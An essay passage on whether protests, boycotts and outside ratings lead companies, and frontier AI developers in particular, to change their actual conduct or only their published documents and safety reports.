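Researchers who study ordinary companies can compare hundreds of cases. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule used reports in The New York Times to examine protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. On average, protests lowered a company's share price by at most about 1 per cent, relative to the price expected from overall market movements. The fall was larger for protests about workers or consumers and for those that received more coverage.

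The effect was weaker for companies that the press already covered heavily, perhaps because investors already had much other information about them. This suggests that protests against Anthropic or OpenAI, which are in the news every day, would move share prices less. Extinction is also neither a labour issue nor an ordinary consumer complaint. Nobody can run the same calculation on the November protest at Anthropic, because it took place on the first day the company's shares traded and there was no earlier price to compare. A fall in the share price would show that managers had a reason to respond, but not whether they did.

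In *Keeping up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. They counted how often the boycotted companies publicised their good works and values before and after each boycott. The companies made significantly more such claims afterwards. The increase was larger when the boycott attracted more media attention, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had already been making many such claims.

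Anthropic fits that description well. It has a reputation to protect, it often talks about its values, and Amodei's essay came 12 days after a well-publicised attack on its "safety branding". From this study alone, a reader would have predicted an announcement about safety. But if Anthropic does move more than 100 engineers to other work, that is more than publicity. Boycotted companies can also do good works and advertise them, so a burst of press releases does not show that nothing else has changed.

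Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found a change in behaviour in *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). They followed several hundred American companies that KLD, an agency serving ethical investors, rated for their environmental record. KLD had expanded its coverage to many more companies, so these received a first rating for reasons unrelated to anything they had recently done. Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. (Chatterji later became OpenAI's chief economist.)

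The improvement was greatest where it was cheap and in heavily regulated industries. Publishing a safety framework costs little, which helps explain why an AI company with a low grade might do it. But governments regulate AI companies lightly, which is a reason to doubt that grades alone will have much effect on them. In the AI Safety Index, Meta's grade rose after a bad one, while xAI's fell.

Chatterji and Toffel could also measure what the companies did, because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. No equivalent figure exists for AI, so companies that want a better grade have an incentive to improve their documents first.

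### Do companies change anything besides documents?

The AI cases follow much the same pattern. Google and xAI published missing reports within weeks of being criticized, and Anthropic revised its proposals for Congress in six weeks. No case clearly shows that outside criticism alone made a frontier developer slow down. Both summer training pauses followed break-ins, and the November delay has several possible causes.

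Criticism seems to lead to new documents more often than to delays, probably because a few employees can write a model card from tests the company has already run, while a company that delays a training run may lose its lead. The evidence is also somewhat biased, because outsiders can see a new document immediately but may never learn that a company postponed a model after its executives argued about it.

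Changes to documents can still be valuable. A model card lets outsiders check what a company tested and ask about specific omissions, as they did when Google didn't name its testers. A published safety framework also lets employees point out when their managers are breaking the company's own rules. But unless a law or contract prevents it, a company can reverse changes made in response to critics just as easily when it faces pressure from competitors.

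Critics won their largest concession in OpenAI's restructuring, the only case where officials could have stopped the company. This suggests that embarrassment alone can bring small concessions, but that large ones usually require pressure from someone with power. One strong case is limited evidence for a general rule, though, and official power doesn't guarantee success. The attorneys general who could have stopped OpenAI still let it remove its limit on profits.

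Employees have a different kind of power, because companies compete for them. Amodei claims that rivals copy the practices that attract recruits. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements, and both OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. These responses suggest that managers care what their researchers think.

The best target for criticism depends on what the critic wants. A critic who wants a company to publish a missing safety report can go to a journalist. One who wants the company to slow down has to persuade someone who can delay a training run. Until Congress passes a law, nearly everyone in the United States with that power works for the companies.
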